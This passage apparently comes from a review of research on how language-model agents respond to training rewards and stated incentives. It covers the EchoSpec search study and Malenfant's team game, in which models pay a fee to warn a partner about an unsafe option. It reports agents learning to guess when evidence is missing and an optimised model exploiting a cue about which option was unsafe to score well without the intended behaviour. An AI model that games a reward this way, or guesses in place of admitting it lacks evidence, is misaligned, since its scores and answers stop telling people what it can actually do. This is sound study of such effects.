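A search agent can also stop too early because its training never rewarded continuing to search. *EchoSpec* (2026) tested agents on searches that varied in how many pages repeated the same claim. With one such page, the agents reached the primary evidence in 53% to 72% of runs, but with eight, in only 20% to 31%. Exact-match training also taught agents to guess, which takes no more work than declining to answer. When the evidence was missing altogether, Qwen2.5-7B declined to answer 47% of the questions before training and between 3% and 14% after 100 steps.

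### Models that must pay to help a team

All these models learned from rewards they received after acting. Malenfant (2026), in *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models*, instead told models the costs and rewards of effort before they chose. Each model could answer an easy question for a reward of 0.35, or give that up and pay a fee to learn which of a partner's options was unsafe. The warning helped only the partner, but it allowed the team to succeed. The team's reward was all or nothing, and the model received a share.

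In the main test, a script controlled the partner, so paying for the information guaranteed the team's success and answering the easy question ruled it out. With two players and a team reward worth 1 in total, a selfish player should pay when

$$\text{share} > 0.35 + \text{fee}$$

because the right side is everything it gives up. At a fee of 0.10, for example, it should pay only if its share is above 45%.

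Malenfant varied the share and the fee over 3,015 decisions per model. The share at which a model began to pay more than half the time differed from the prediction by an average of 0.013 for GPT-5.6 Sol, 0.024 for Nemotron-3 Ultra and 0.030 for Claude Opus 4.8. GPT-5.6 Sol never paid when its share was just below the boundary and always paid when it was just above.

The other two models paid more than half the time at every share and fee. Claude Fable 5 paid in 97.9% of the decisions where paying left it worse off, although it correctly identified the better-paid option every time Malenfant asked. Claude Opus 4.8 also made no mistakes about the payoffs, yet it paid in 46.3% of such decisions. Some of their written explanations acknowledged the loss and prioritized protecting the partner from the unsafe option. A worker with the same concern for colleagues would also need a smaller bonus.

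The results are strong evidence that some models respond to stated incentives much as a contract theorist would expect. They are weaker evidence about effort, because the fee was only deducted from a score, and accepting it took the model hardly any more work. Malenfant also did not compare the all-or-nothing team reward with a graded one.

In another experiment, an automatic method repeatedly rewrote the instructions for the model Muse Spark 1.1 to raise its score when both players were free to choose. The team's success rate rose from 22.2% to 100%, but the share of decisions in which the model paid for information fell from 51.1% to 0.3%. The unsafe option in these games was always the one that looked most valuable, so the model could use the new instructions to identify it without paying. When Malenfant removed this link between apparent value and safety, success fell to 12.5%. It fell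 to zero when the least valuable option became the unsafe one.
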